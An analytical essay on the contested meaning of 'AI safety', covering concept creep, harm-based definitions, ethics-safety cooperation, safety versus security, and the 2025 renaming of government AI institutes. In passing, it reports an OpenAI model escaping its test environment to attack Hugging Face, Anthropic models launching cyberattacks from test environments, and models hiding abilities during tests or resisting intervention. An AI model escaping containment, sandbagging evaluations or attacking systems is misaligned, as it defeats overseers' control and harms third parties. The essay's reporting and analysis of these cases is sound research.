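People who want safety to remain a separate field object that if the word covers every harm, it no longer identifies any particular one. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines how the meaning of "safety" has widened, using a theory from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against those with less power. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder acts, including single and unintended ones.

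Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where people usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that safety in AI has expanded to include other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk. It has also expanded from injury and severe trauma to less severe effects on users' moods and emotional wellbeing.

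Fearnley and Habli draw their evidence from a collection of documents. The British government's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and effects on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the definition to cover poor labour practices in the making of AI. For milder harms, Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who would add offensive language and emotional wellbeing to safety tests. They do not count how often people use the word in each sense, or follow one kind of document through time, so their evidence shows how broadly the term is used now better than it shows how that use has changed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases, offers some support from within engineering. It describes a field that traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm, increasingly includes some psychological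 harm, and has struggled with the expansion.

Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk as a recent addition to safety, whereas in Krueger's history it came first. Both accounts can be right, because Fearnley and Habli begin with engineers' use of "safety" and Krueger begins with a particular community's use of "AI safety".

Fearnley and Habli think the widening could improve safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) by forcing developers to state which harms they have considered. They also warn that treating everything as a safety issue could leave the concept "operationally meaningless", and they do not judge whether the widening is good overall. They quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who complained after the 2023 summit that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The harm-based definition is a little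 narrower, since it leaves out legitimacy and flourishing.

### Which harms come first

A broad definition can still be useful. Medicine, for example, covers both cancer and acne. Health officials, however, have rough common measures, such as years of healthy life, to help them divide a budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to judge every project by its merit in reducing harm, but offer no such measure.

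A field defined by harm would still need a way to estimate the probability of harms and compare their severity. Suppose a funder can pay for either a project that would prevent 2,000 unfair job rejections or one that would lower the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. Both fit the definition. Estimates of the reduction in risk range from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, so the disaster project would save between 0.1 and 100 lives in expectation. If the funder considers 100 unfair rejections as bad as one death, the hiring project is worth 20 lives, and the better choice depends on which estimate is right. If the funder considers 10,000 rejections as bad as one death, the hiring project is worth 0.2 lives, which is less than the disaster project is worth on all but the lowest estimates.

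Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that research on catastrophes would suffer if the field were defined by harm. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not prevent more harm, but give no estimate. Many people who fear extinction expect that it would, so the two sides could adopt the same definition and still disagree about most grants.

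They could also disagree about what harm is. In the hiring case, managers used to hire 15 of every 100 qualified women, and the model led the company to interview none. If harm means being worse off than under the old system, the model harmed 15 of every 100. If it means being worse off than if the managers had treated women as they treated men, the model harmed 30. If an unfair rejection is itself a harm, the model harmed all 100. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in a footnote that safety research takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure it, and that work challenging these assumptions often falls outside the field. The debate over what counts as harm would then take place largely outside the field, even though it determines what the field includes.

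Sociotechnical researchers also make this argument within AI safety. Weidinger and colleagues accept that choosing which harms to measure is a value judgement, and want legitimate institutions to set the thresholds for acceptable performance. Dobbe criticises the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of AI risks by 96 experts, for listing risks without discussing how its writers chose them. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger ask who decides which harms are "significant". They point out that engineers once designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies for the average man, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates as a result. They also ask whether people should give up justice or democracy for safety at all.

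The harm-based definition therefore shifts the dispute to which harms come first and who decides. That is some progress, because a researcher who wants to set discrimination aside would have to argue that it matters less, not just that it isn't safety. The definition also carries a risk for whichever side has less influence. Separate ethics and safety teams can each defend a budget, however small. If a company merged them, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, one manager would set the priorities for both and could cut either kind of work while still reporting unchanged spending on safety.

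## The case for two fields that cooperate

Some researchers would keep AI safety and AI ethics separate, each with its own methods and budget, but have them work together on shared problems and policies. They accept that auditing hiring software and testing models for deception take different skills, but they think people on both sides exaggerate their disagreements.

### Baum's new line

At the White House workshops of 2016, Conn also noticed that researchers who insisted on discussing only short-term issues went on to describe work on control, transparency and bias, all of which would also matter for far more advanced AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to explain why the two sides still quarrelled. He called them presentists, who wanted attention on existing AI, and futurists, who wanted it on AI that might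 transform the world.

In Baum's account, many futurists began with ethics. They reasoned that if all lives count equally and future people could far outnumber the living, then whatever shapes the distant future matters most, and AI might shape it. Presentists began with systems they could build and test, and some later turned to those systems' effects on society. Baum found it ironic that the belief in equality that makes people oppose racial bias also led futurists to pass over it.

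He proposed drawing the line instead between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be on the same side, and could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They could also support technical research that helps at any level of capability, such as work on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and get people who understand AI into government, where their expertise would still be useful as the technology advanced.

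Baum recommended starting with near-term issues, because AI researchers and politicians find them easier to take seriously. He expected some of the people recruited this way to become interested in the distant future later. An ethics researcher might resent having their work treated as a way to recruit people to someone else's cause. But Baum also had an argument that doesn't depend on converting anyone. The AI that is a long-term concern today will eventually be a near-term one, and researchers who are used to asking about social effects will probably ask about its effects too.

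Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh proposed a more equal exchange between the two sides in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the long term should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could affect later outcomes. People working on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

### Four distinctions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

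These proposals kept the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which Prunkl and Whittlestone thought were causing part of the trouble. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they found that writers used the labels for four different things, sometimes mixing them within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI is.

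Two hypothetical projects show how the four can vary separately. One is an audit of a hiring model already in use, and the other is a study of whether governments could use today's face recognition to weaken democracy for generations.

| Dimension | Audit of the hiring model | Study of surveillance and democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Current | Current |
| Impacts: how far ahead are the effects? | Immediate | Up to generations ahead |
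| Certainty: how well do people understand the effects? | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Extremity: how large could the effects be? | Limited to the applicants | Whole countries |

The audit is near-term on every row, but the surveillance study is near-term only on the first. A field that studied only advanced AI would miss the surveillance study, as would one that studied only documented harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this gap. They studied the medium- and long-term effects of current or slightly better systems because they thought others had neglected them. They classed the AI Now Institute's work as focused on current capabilities and immediate impacts. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI looked at long-term impacts across all levels of capability.

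Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels could mislead people in an argument. Oren Etzioni had cited a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon, and therefore that Nick Bostrom's warnings were misplaced. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

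Prunkl and Whittlestone support their claim of confusion with quotations from five earlier publications, which show that the terms were ambiguous but not how many disagreements the ambiguity caused. Some disagreements would remain even if the terms were perfectly defined. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the most extreme harms tend to be the least certain, and that people weigh severity and certainty differently. People also disagree about whether they owe more to the living than to future generations, and whether to help the worst off first. Researchers who state these views openly may still choose different projects, but they are less likely to misread each other's arguments.

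### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can also cooperate without settling such questions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed a legal idea called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, gave the example of people who agree on protecting endangered species but not on why. Stix and Maas proposed that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns reach such agreements on selected AI policies while keeping their separate views.

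In such an agreement, everyone can read the rule the same way and know that the others want it for different reasons. This differs from a boundary object, which depends on people reading the same words differently.

Suppose a legislature is considering mandatory outside audits of AI systems, similar to the certification scheme that Stix and Maas sketch. An ethics researcher supports the law because an auditor could find that a hiring model rejects qualified women, and the women could use the finding in court. A safety researcher supports it because an auditor could find that a model hides its abilities during tests, and because a regulator that has practised on today's systems will be better prepared for dangerous ones. Neither has to accept the other's forecast, as long as both agree that the auditor must be independent of the company, have access to the system and its records, and report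 to a regulator.

The agreement becomes harder to keep as the law becomes more detailed. The ethics researcher will want the law to cover any system that makes decisions about people, however simple, while the safety researcher will want it to cover the most capable models, whatever people use them for. The ethics researcher will usually want test results published, but the safety researcher may want some kept secret, such as those showing how a model helps to design a pathogen.

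A law could cover both kinds of system, but someone would have to divide the budget. Suppose the regulator can pay for 1,000 weeks of auditing a year, and a hiring product takes two weeks to audit while one of the largest models takes 50. The regulator could audit 500 hiring products, 20 large models, or 250 hiring products and ten large models. Each additional large model it audits means 25 fewer hiring products audited. The two researchers supported the law without resolving their differing reasons for it, and those reasons now determine how each would spend the regulator's money.

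### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

The budget would be easier to divide if the same audits helped with both problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a reason to think some would. Most writers on existential risk from AI describe a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

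In an example with invented numbers, a society can at first survive any shock smaller than 10. Five separate problems caused by AI each lower that limit by 1.5, leaving it at 2.5. A shock of 4, which the society would once have survived, now destroys it. Kasirzadeh expects the real process to be worse than simple addition, because the problems would reinforce each other.

Kasirzadeh's own scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of disinformation, the public does not trust anyone who tries to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

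If disinformation, surveillance and job losses could together lead to extinction, someone who cares only about preventing extinction still has a reason to fund research on them. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to study how such harms combine as seriously as they study superintelligence. For decisive risks, such as those from superintelligence, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, which build up from smaller harms, separate bodies would each monitor one part of society and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across banks.

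Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread quickly than that its damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, saying that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives a funder no estimate of how likely such a collapse is.

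The argument also covers only part of AI ethics because, as Kasirzadeh accepts, not every social harm could contribute to a collapse. A society might discriminate against women in hiring for a century and remain stable, and accumulative risk would then give no reason to stop the discrimination. Silva's complaint would apply again, because discrimination would matter only if it endangered everybody.

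### Häggström's alliance against acceleration

Häggström reaches a similar conclusion about cooperation from a political argument. He adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation and excessive caution will delay the benefits of AI, and he counts Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun among them. Any two of the three camps could side against the third. Ethics and acceleration were on the same side in a public debate in June 2023, when LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether AI posed an existential risk. Émile Torres groups safety with acceleration because both have roots in the TESCREAL movements and because, in Torres's view, safety researchers will join the race once they think they have solved alignment.

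Häggström prefers to put ethics and safety together, since people in both fields want AI companies to be more careful. He once found Torres's grouping absurd, but now concedes that some facts support it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on racing, and until recently many safety researchers avoided even talking about slowing AI down.

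An alliance makes little sense if each field can gain only at the other's expense. Häggström points out that this depends on whether total attention to AI's dangers is fixed. If publicity about extinction makes people take all of those dangers more seriously, ethics could get a smaller share of a larger total and still gain. He cites two early studies that give this some support, one of them an experiment by Friedrich with only 82 participants, but calls neither conclusive.

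He also suggests a concession from his own side. Safety researchers often appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Häggström has done so himself, but he now thinks this puts off people who might otherwise agree, and he would rather tell them that they and their families could die within years. He is less conciliatory when he speculates about why ethics researchers dismiss existential risk, and this may annoy readers he hopes to win over. One reason he suggests is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone.

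His essay ends with an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote just after ChatGPT came out that people who want less racist AI and people who fear AI will kill them should work together. Alexander argued that AI companies cannot control their systems, so neither group can get what it wants. This reasoning applies to a chatbot that produces slurs against its maker's wishes, but not to a company that fully controls its hiring model and is content with the results.

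### An association for both fields

The largest attempt to put cooperation into practice is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, IASEAI originated after the Bletchley Park summit. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a legal entity that November. It now has more than 2,000 members.

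The people who joined the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI are the best evidence that it is more than a safety group with a broader name. Surf Wiki's article on the association lists Bengio, Tegmark, Alondra Nelson and Kate Crawford on its steering committee. In 2016 Crawford had called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The council includes Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and criticised the pause letter, and Francesca Rossi, who helped to found AIES. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate.

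The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI there. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, and the meeting ended with a ten-point call to action. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Its programme included a workshop on manipulation and information integrity and a panel on human rights. The *Proceedings of IASEAI Conference* include papers on privacy in language models and on which tasks people want robots to take over. The subjects are mixed, but researchers can share a programme without working together.

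Much of the association's known funding comes from one side. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, recommended a $1.85 million grant in February 2025 and announced another of $1.95 million in July 2026. Both were for general support, so the association did not have to spend them on a particular kind of risk. But an ethics researcher who distrusts the institute could reasonably ask whether the association would oppose it on an important question.

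### Where agreement runs out

Transparency is the easiest subject for the two fields to agree on, because neither gives anything up by asking for it. CDAC's director chairs an IASEAI working group on people's right to know when AI shapes decisions about them. A rejected job applicant needs that information, and so does anyone trying to find out how much authority people have already handed to machines.

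Calls for international "red lines", things that no AI system or user may do, have also attracted wide support. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, called on governments to agree on such limits, and speakers at IASEAI's second conference took up the demand, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*. The call left governments to choose the limits, so someone who wanted to ban mass surveillance could sign alongside someone who wanted to ban self-replicating AI, and they would not have to argue about priorities until negotiations began.

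Whether companies should release their models openly is a harder question. Anyone can download an open model, so outside researchers can audit it without the company's permission, and small organisations do not have to depend on a few large firms. But people can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. The Future of Life Institute has asked the US government to require thorough testing of advanced open models, and to hold developers legally responsible if they do not take reasonable measures against retraining for illegal purposes. Such rules might well persuade developers to keep their models closed. Mitchell works for Hugging Face, whose main business is sharing open models. To counter concentrated power, the institute proposes public computing facilities for researchers, which would help them build their own models but not inspect a company's closed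 one.

Proposals to halt development divide people even more sharply. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed. The institute described the signatories as "a stunningly broad coalition" that included faith leaders, national security staff and actors. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. For researchers who think superintelligence is a fantasy, the ban would not remove any of the products they object to.

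A few months earlier, the AI Now Institute had helped lead a separate coalition against the Trump administration's plan for AI. Its co-director Amba Kak listed the coalition's concerns as "our jobs, our air, water, our children", and expected the White House to answer each by pointing to China. Safety researchers who want a slowdown hear the same answer. The two groups could oppose that argument together, but a ban on superintelligence would not by itself protect jobs or clean air, and people might still be able to build a superintelligence under rules on jobs and pollution.

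## Security as a third field and the choices of governments

A government that founds an institute or drafts a law has to decide what the institute or law will cover, whereas researchers can cooperate across two fields without agreeing on a definition. In 2023 the British and American governments both put "safety" in the names of their new AI institutes. By mid-2025 both had removed it, and Britain had replaced it with "security", which has an older technical meaning.

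### Harm with and without an attacker

Engineers usually use "safety" when the harm is unintended and "security" when someone intends it. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) say AI researchers should do the same, and they explain the distinction with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message.

Noise on the line may corrupt Alice's message to Bob, so she adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message and Bob recomputes from what he receives. Suppose the message is 4, 7, 2 and the checksum is the sum, 13 (real checksums are more elaborate). If noise turns the 7 into a 1, Bob gets a sum of 7 instead of 13 and knows something went wrong. But an adversary, Eve, can change the 7 to a 9 and the checksum to 15, and Bob won't notice. To prevent this, Alice needs a code that she computes from the message together with a secret key known only to her and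 Bob. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she can't produce a matching code.

The checksum fails against Eve because, unlike noise, she adapts to it. For the same reason, a car that drives well in heavy rain may still be easy to hack. Lin and colleagues think clear terms would help regulators match remedies to causes, with tests before release for unintended failures, and cybersecurity standards and incident response plans for attacks.

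They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. An attacker might steal secrets, alter the system's data or behaviour, or stop it from running.

This line does not separate safety from ethics. Lin and colleagues call a medical system with embedded biases unsafe, however well it protects patients' records, and they count existential risk as a safety matter too. But their definitions of safety and security leave a gap. If a company knows that its hiring model rejects qualified women and keeps using it, the harm is no longer unintended, but nobody has attacked the system. A criminal who trains his own model to commit fraud does not attack an AI system either. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security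 matter in their examples, although their formal definition covers only attacks on the system. The footnote in the 2016 accidents paper had distinguished misuse from such attacks.

### Customers who are also attackers

A chatbot's user can be both a customer and an attacker. The company invites her to type whatever she likes, and she may use that access to coax the model into producing something its makers trained it to refuse. Eve, the eavesdropper in standard cryptography examples, is instead an outsider. Lin and colleagues classify deliberate attempts like the user's as a security problem, and wrong medical advice to a trusting user as a safety problem.

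A company that runs a chatbot often can't tell whether a user intends harm. Suppose a parent, a novelist and a poisoner all ask which household products are dangerous to swallow. The model gives each of them the same answer, but only the poisoner intends harm. The engineers can't sort these cases by intent because they don't know what each user intends, so they must design one policy for all three.

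The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Safety researchers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers first try to get round that training, so the safeguard is only as good as its security. Lin and colleagues warn that fixing a problem on one side can create one on the other. Training a model to withstand attacks may make it less accurate or less fair with ordinary users, and publishing how it works helps attackers as well as the people who debug it.

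AI agents, which act on computer systems without a person directing each step, blur the distinction further. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the American government's growing control of AI, Leicht writes that an internal OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment without instruction and carried out a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. By Lin and colleagues' definitions this was a safety failure, because OpenAI did not intend it. But for Hugging Face it was an intrusion that called for the same defences as an attack by a criminal.

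Analysts at CNAS (2026), a defence research organisation in Washington, explain why enemy tampering and misalignment only partly overlap. Many of the same tools detect and limit both, and a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. But misalignment can arise in training with no adversary involved, and may get worse as systems become more capable.

### The case for a security framing

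Security specialists start from an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary reach it. With the poisoned hiring data, the asset is the record of past decisions, the adversary is the employee with a grudge, and the vulnerability is his permission to edit the files. The company can stop him by removing that permission, without settling what makes a hiring decision fair. People who study a future superintelligence can rarely specify the asset, adversary and vulnerability this precisely.

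Security methods are also well established. Companies already control who can enter a system, hire people to attack it before criminals do, and plan how to recover from attacks. A tester who breaks through a safeguard has shown that it fails, and this can persuade a sceptic who doesn't accept any forecast about AI.

Security also attracts political support that "safety" was losing. In March 2024 a panel of White House advisers discussed what AI safety should include. One attendee told Albergotti that mixing political subjects such as content moderation with unpolitical ones such as bioweapons might lead conservatives to dismiss the whole field as "woke AI". By contrast, in June 2026 the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote in support of the government's capacity to evaluate and monitor the most advanced AI, and sent copies to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and three members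 of the cabinet. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI policy because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. This support helps to explain why officials like the word "security".

A security framing can include threats that don't require an attacker. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, published in The Strategist, describes a study in which 64 experts assessed five AI threats to Australia using the method Britain uses for its national risk assessment. One threat was people relying on incompetent or untrustworthy AI agents, and another was agents exceeding their authority or pursuing their own goals.

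### Khlaaf's objection

The most detailed criticism comes from safety engineering. Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the 2016 workshop in New York. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on nuclear power. Starr held that technologists should measure a risk and that, in a democracy, the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life.

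Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and a system at the highest level no more than one in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast these figures with AI companies' promises, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". These promises include no number and do not define a catastrophe. The companies therefore both measure the risk and decide how much of it everyone else must bear.

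Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI safety researchers as well as the military. They argue that redefining safety as alignment, or as the absence of dangerous capabilities, separated the word from reliability and made it possible for politicians to dismiss it. US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety", although safety engineering is part of what makes power plants reliable.

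They also argue that ranking security above safety undermines security, because each affects the other. A military that adopts a commercial language model takes on its flaws and gives enemies new ways to attack, for instance through the data and software used to build the model. A system that is easy to corrupt may choose the wrong targets. General tests of a model will not show whether it is fit for such a task. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general.

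In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that Britain's renamed institute might investigate these weaknesses. But she warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" that would approve military systems before they were ready.

Her objection is persuasive for a system with a defined job, such as choosing targets, but less so for a chatbot. Somebody has to test whether a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon, and no customer will specify that use in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West also treated the idea that models might cause harm on their own as speculative, which is hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack is also a good example of their point about ranking, because a safety failure at one company became a security breach at another.

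The Center for AI Policy, which worries about dangerous AI more than Khlaaf does, makes a simpler version of the complaint in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It compares attending only to misuse with ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is".

### Two American meanings of safety

Governments had given "safety" incompatible meanings before any of them turned to "security". Wang compares two American documents. One is the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems". Wang takes this to mean keeping the risks of ordinary use within acceptable limits. Developers should restrict the data they use, submit to independent audits, and prevent harms, including discrimination.

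SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk, mainly addressed incidents that kill many people or do very great financial damage. Its supporters were concerned partly about malicious people using a model in ways its makers never planned, and partly about the models themselves.

A system could therefore be safe under one document and unsafe under the other. A hiring model that rejects every qualified woman fails the Blueprint's test in ordinary use, but it causes no mass casualties, and SB 1047 did not address that kind of harm. A chatbot might pass every audit for discrimination and still help somebody attack a power grid. Neither document bound any company, because the Blueprint was only guidance and California's governor vetoed the bill.

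Wang describes safety as a boundary object, a term that different groups can share without agreeing on its meaning. This helps explain how national security entered the subject. American limits on exporting advanced chips to China are mostly about competition between the two countries, but they also restrict who can train the most capable models, so people who fear AI can support them alongside people who fear China. The shared term supports the kind of working arrangement that Star had in mind.

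Wang sees a drawback in this kind of agreement. Rivalry with China gives each country a reason to hurry, so it may raise the risk of catastrophe as easily as lower it. People who have agreed to call the export limits a safety measure are less likely to ask which effect is larger.

### Harris and the Bletchley summit

The British government announced in September 2023 that its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park would concentrate on "frontier AI", the most capable systems and those still to come. In an Edinburgh Futures Institute essay written before the summit, Vallor and Luger named misuse by "bad actors" and loss of control as two of the summit's priorities. They objected that this left out existing systems that officials considered low-risk, and asked to whom those systems were "low risk".

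Kamala Harris raised a similar question in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. Harris (2023), *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, and calls these threats profound. She then described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased face recognition. She asked of the father, "is that not existential for his family?" She wanted a definition of AI safety that would cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

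Harris used "existential" to mean the ruin of one person's life, not in the researchers' sense. Her examples show that present harms can be grave, but they don't show how to compare a wrongful imprisonment with a small chance of extinction. They worked better as a reply to the summit's agenda, because the organisers had not made that comparison either. Wang takes Harris's question to be whose safety the summit was meant to protect.

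In the same speech, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. Britain launched its own the next day. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) supports only part of Alondra Nelson's complaint that the British institute was narrowing the meaning of safety. The institute would concentrate on the most advanced systems, so a simple hiring model would probably have been outside its scope. But its planned early tests covered biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the document states that "Both AI safety and security are in scope".

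### New names in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

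Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Readers can check that claim against the 2023 plan.

| Subject | Plan for early tests, November 2023 | Ministers' account, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse |
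| Effects on society | Biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm, democracy | Bias and freedom of speech outside the institute's focus |
| Safeguards | How well they withstand attempts to get round them | No separate mention |
| Loss of control | Deception of human operators, self-replication, resistance to intervention | Risks "from the models themselves" |

"Always" is therefore inaccurate as a description of the institute's stated scope, which had included bias, but it may be a fairer description of its emphasis. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names and both governments, said that it had focused on security "from the start". The Center for AI Policy's reading, that the institute would now consider only harms with a clear perpetrator, also turned out to be too strong. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle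 (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not safely ignore this.

Kyle also told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If those programmes had enough money and authority, this would be an ordinary division of labour. But one critic said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, and feared that this would leave a range of harms unaddressed.

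The American change followed on 3 June, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick gave a political reason, complaining that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He did not mention bias, but "censorship" was a common conservative term for content moderation.

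The U.S. Department of Commerce said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also evaluate foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour, compare American AI with that of the country's adversaries, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The announcement mentions "safety" only in the old name and omits loss of control, which Kyle had kept. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, called the change a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition.

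The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Governments had founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The new name commits them to a method and leaves open which harms they measure, so institutes with different remits can all belong. The summits' names changed in a similar way. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

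### Whether the research changed

An institute's name and its research can change independently. Before it was renamed, Britain's AI Safety Institute had planned research on societal impacts and reported that it had hired Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead it.

The AI Security Institute's later work shows more continuity on loss of control than on bias. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's testing environments, so under the new name its staff were still giving very capable models room to act. In 2026 the institute described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough for either remit. It had also moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

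In the United States, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and Budd cited it in his letter. The evaluation's title includes the words "Shortcomings and Risks". Its subject matches Lutnick's instruction to evaluate foreign systems, which is part of CAISI's new remit.

Neither example settles whether researchers stopped studying bias. Finding out would require sorting each institute's publications by subject and comparing the years before and after 2025, allowing for projects that were already under way. Ministers' statements are better evidence of what governments wanted to be seen doing than of what their scientists worked on.

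### Paris and Washington in 2026

Leicht argues that by 2026 American security officials were taking control of the most advanced AI, often reacting to one alarm at a time. The administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took the model off the market until the company showed officials how its filters blocked dangerous requests. Executive order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, directed the NSA to define which models concern the national security authorities. CAISI, which had seemed close to disappearing, regained influence because officials needed its expertise.

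Leicht sees secrecy as the danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, two independent organisations, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If an intelligence agency had done so instead, outsiders might have learned little. Secrecy would also hamper ethics researchers, who cannot check a system for discrimination if its design and results are classified. Leicht accepts that the threats are real and that governments will act on them, but would keep civilian agencies and outside evaluators involved.

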